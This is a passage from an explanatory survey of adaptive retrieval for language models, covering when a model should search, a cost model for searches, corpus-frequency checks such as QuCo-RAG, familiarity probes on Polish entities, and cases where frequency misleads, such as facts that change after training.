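A later test was less encouraging. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should search, and tested them on 500 questions from each of six datasets. These are the results for two of the datasets.

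| Rule for searching | Natural Questions: accuracy | Searches per question | TriviaQA: accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.6% | 0 | 63.6% | 0 |
| Always | 49.6% | 1 | 61.0% | 1 |
| Page views | 49.8% | 0.92 | 63.2% | 0.15 |
| Frequency in text | 49.8% | 0.96 | 63.2% | 0.04 |
| Model's token uncertainty | 50.6% | 0.58 | 65.0% | 0.22 |
| Perfect choice | 60.8% | 0.55 | 73.6% | 0.36 |

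Marina and colleagues conclude that outside information such as popularity can match methods based on the model's uncertainty, with fewer calls to the model. But the two popularity rules mostly learned whether searching suited each dataset as a whole. They searched for nearly every Natural Questions item and few TriviaQA items, so they did no better than always searching on Natural Questions and never searching on TriviaQA. Popularity may have worked better on PopQA because its subjects range widely in fame and the thresholds depended on the kind of fact.

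### When a search is worth its cost

A search is worthwhile if the errors it prevents cost more than the search does:

L × (accuracy with search − accuracy without search) > c

Here L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of a search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses typical prices to set the cost of a search at 500 generated tokens, plus a quarter of a generated token for each token the model reads. A search that returns 400 tokens therefore costs as much as generating 500 + 0.25 × 400 = 600 tokens.

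Suppose an error is as bad for the user as using 6,000 extra tokens. A search that uses 600 tokens is then worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than 600/6,000, or 10 percentage points. In this invented example, the model is right 70% of the time when it searches, and its accuracy without searching rises by 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in frequency.

| Times the fact appears in training text | Accuracy without search | Expected cost without search | Expected cost with search |
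|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 35% | 3,900 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 65% | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 1,200 | 2,400 |

Searching and answering without a search are equally good when the model's own accuracy is 60%, which corresponds to about 4,600 occurrences. Below that number, searching is better. If an error counted ten times as much, the threshold would rise to about 18,500. Above about 21,500, the model is more accurate without searching, so even a free search would do harm.

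Searching can also make models more likely to answer questions they should decline. Across nine models, Xie and colleagues found that searching raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. If no source records when Newton's grandmother died, a search could make a model more likely to invent a year.

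### Checking each sentence against the training text

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use corpus counts both before and during an answer. Their method has two checks:

1. Before the model answers, a program finds the names in the question and averages their counts in the 4 trillion tokens behind the OLMo 2 models. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia and gives the model three passages.
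2. After each sentence, a small model extracts the claims as a subject, a relation and an object. The program counts how many stretches of 1,000 tokens contain both the subject and the object. If any pair has a count of zero, it searches for the subject and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

One question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's title was rare, so the first check triggered a search, and the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski as the director. It then invented a mother called Anna Żuławski. The two names never appeared together, so the second check triggered a search for "Xawery Żuławski mother", which led to the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

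The table shows how often answers exactly matched the correct answer on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. The best alternative differs from model to model.

| Model | No search | Best alternative | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.1% | 25.3% | 32.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 33.3% | 37.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.4% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
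| GPT-5, chat version | 50.1% | 51.0% | 59.7% |

The gains for the GPT models are less certain than the exact-match scores suggest, because exact match penalises correct answers that are worded differently. On F1, which gives partial credit to answers that match only some of the words, QuCo-RAG's lead over the best alternative falls from 8.7 points to 3.2 for GPT-5 and from 4.6 to 1.0 for GPT-4.1. The leads for OLMo and Qwen remain large.

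The second check contributed more than the first. OLMo 2 7B scored 27.6% without the second check and 30.2% without the first. The first check alone still did better than searching once for every question (23.7%), with fewer searches. Raising the first check's threshold from 1,000 to 10 million hardly changed the full method's accuracy, so the exact definition of "rare" mattered little. Some of the full method's advantage may come from better search queries, since some other methods searched for names the model had made up.

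The published results also show no simple frequency threshold for deciding when to run a single search. For OLMo 2 7B, searching once raised accuracy by about 6 points when the names in the question averaged at most 50 occurrences, made almost no difference between 51 and 1,000, and raised it by about 4 points above 1,000. A question that needs several facts can combine famous names with an obscure fact, so the average name count is a poor guide to which facts the model lacks.

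### Reading familiarity before the model answers

A familiarity probe needs no corpus once it is trained. Brzezinka tested whether the probes that separate real Polish entities from invented ones could also be used to decide which questions a model should answer. The test used 240 real and 80 invented entities with the largest Bielik, Gemma 4, PLLuM and Qwen3 models in the study.

Each method ranked the entities from safest to riskiest. The score is the average error rate as the model answers more of the list:

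score = (1/n) Σ (errors among the first k entities) / k

The sum runs from k = 1 to n, where n is the number of entities. A lower score is better. The last column gives averages calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Needs an answer first | All four models | Without Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five answers | Yes | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Three detectors that read activations from one answer | Yes | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
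| Familiarity probe | No | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Concentration of activity in a few neurons | No | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Uncertainty about the first token | No | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Averaged over the four models, every detector with access to an answer predicted errors better than the probe. This result depends heavily on Gemma, the only model that declined questions. The judge usually counted its refusals as correct, which favoured methods that had access to them. Without Gemma, the probe was nearly as good as comparing five answers and better than the other three detectors. However, the invented entities probably helped the probe, because it had learned to detect invented names and almost any answer about these entities was wrong.

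The probe's main advantage is that it can send a question to a search engine before the model writes anything. It's less clear that it improves on counting. Brzezinka reports that the probe outperformed page views as a gate for Bielik, with scores of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, but if lower scores are better there too, page views did better.

### Where frequency is the wrong guide

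Counts are least useful when a famous subject has a strong but wrong association. For example, a co-occurrence check would accept Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Min and colleagues found that their co-occurrence check caught only 52% of the false sentences in OLMo 2 7B's wrong answers on one set of questions and 47% on the other. In most of the sentences it missed, the two names appeared together in the training text, but the model gave the wrong relation between them.

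They then added a search for the exact words of the subject, relation and object. This raised detection to 81% and 77%, and accuracy by 2.1 to 2.4 points, but required 39% to 51% more searches. Exact wording is a strict test because the text can state a true claim in many other ways. Both checks also miss aliases, so they can trigger needless searches.

These methods have little to count in an altered problem. The words in the chameleon puzzle are equally familiar whether there are 13 or 15 purple chameleons, and the puzzle has no named subject. A search for the whole changed sentence might find nothing, but that is true of most newly written questions. Looking the puzzle up could even make an error more likely by returning the solution to the famous version. None of these studies tested altered problems.

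Facts that change after training cause a different error. A new company has a count of zero, which correctly triggers a search. But if a well-known company replaces its chief executive after training, the old name still appears with the company thousands of times in the training data. This high count supports an outdated answer and may also make the model confident in it.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, found that on average about 10% of the questions in six common test sets have answers that can change. For example, the original answer to a question about Africa's largest economy was Nigeria, but in 2025 the answer was South Africa. Uncertainty in eleven open models correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.35) with whether an answer could change. GPT-4o's decisions to search were much more closely related to whether the answer could change than to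 any measure of uncertainty. A system that decides when to search therefore needs to consider both how rare the answer is and whether it may have changed.

Outsiders can't count how often something appears in the training text of most leading models. Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's training text as a substitute for that of Qwen, Llama and GPT models, and the gains suggest that the texts overlap enough for this to be useful. The index takes up about 28 terabytes but doesn't need specialised AI chips. Even with exact counts, no single frequency threshold for looking things up would suit every model. On PopQA, GPT-3 needed to search for only 40% of questions with one search method, while the smallest models needed to search for almost all.
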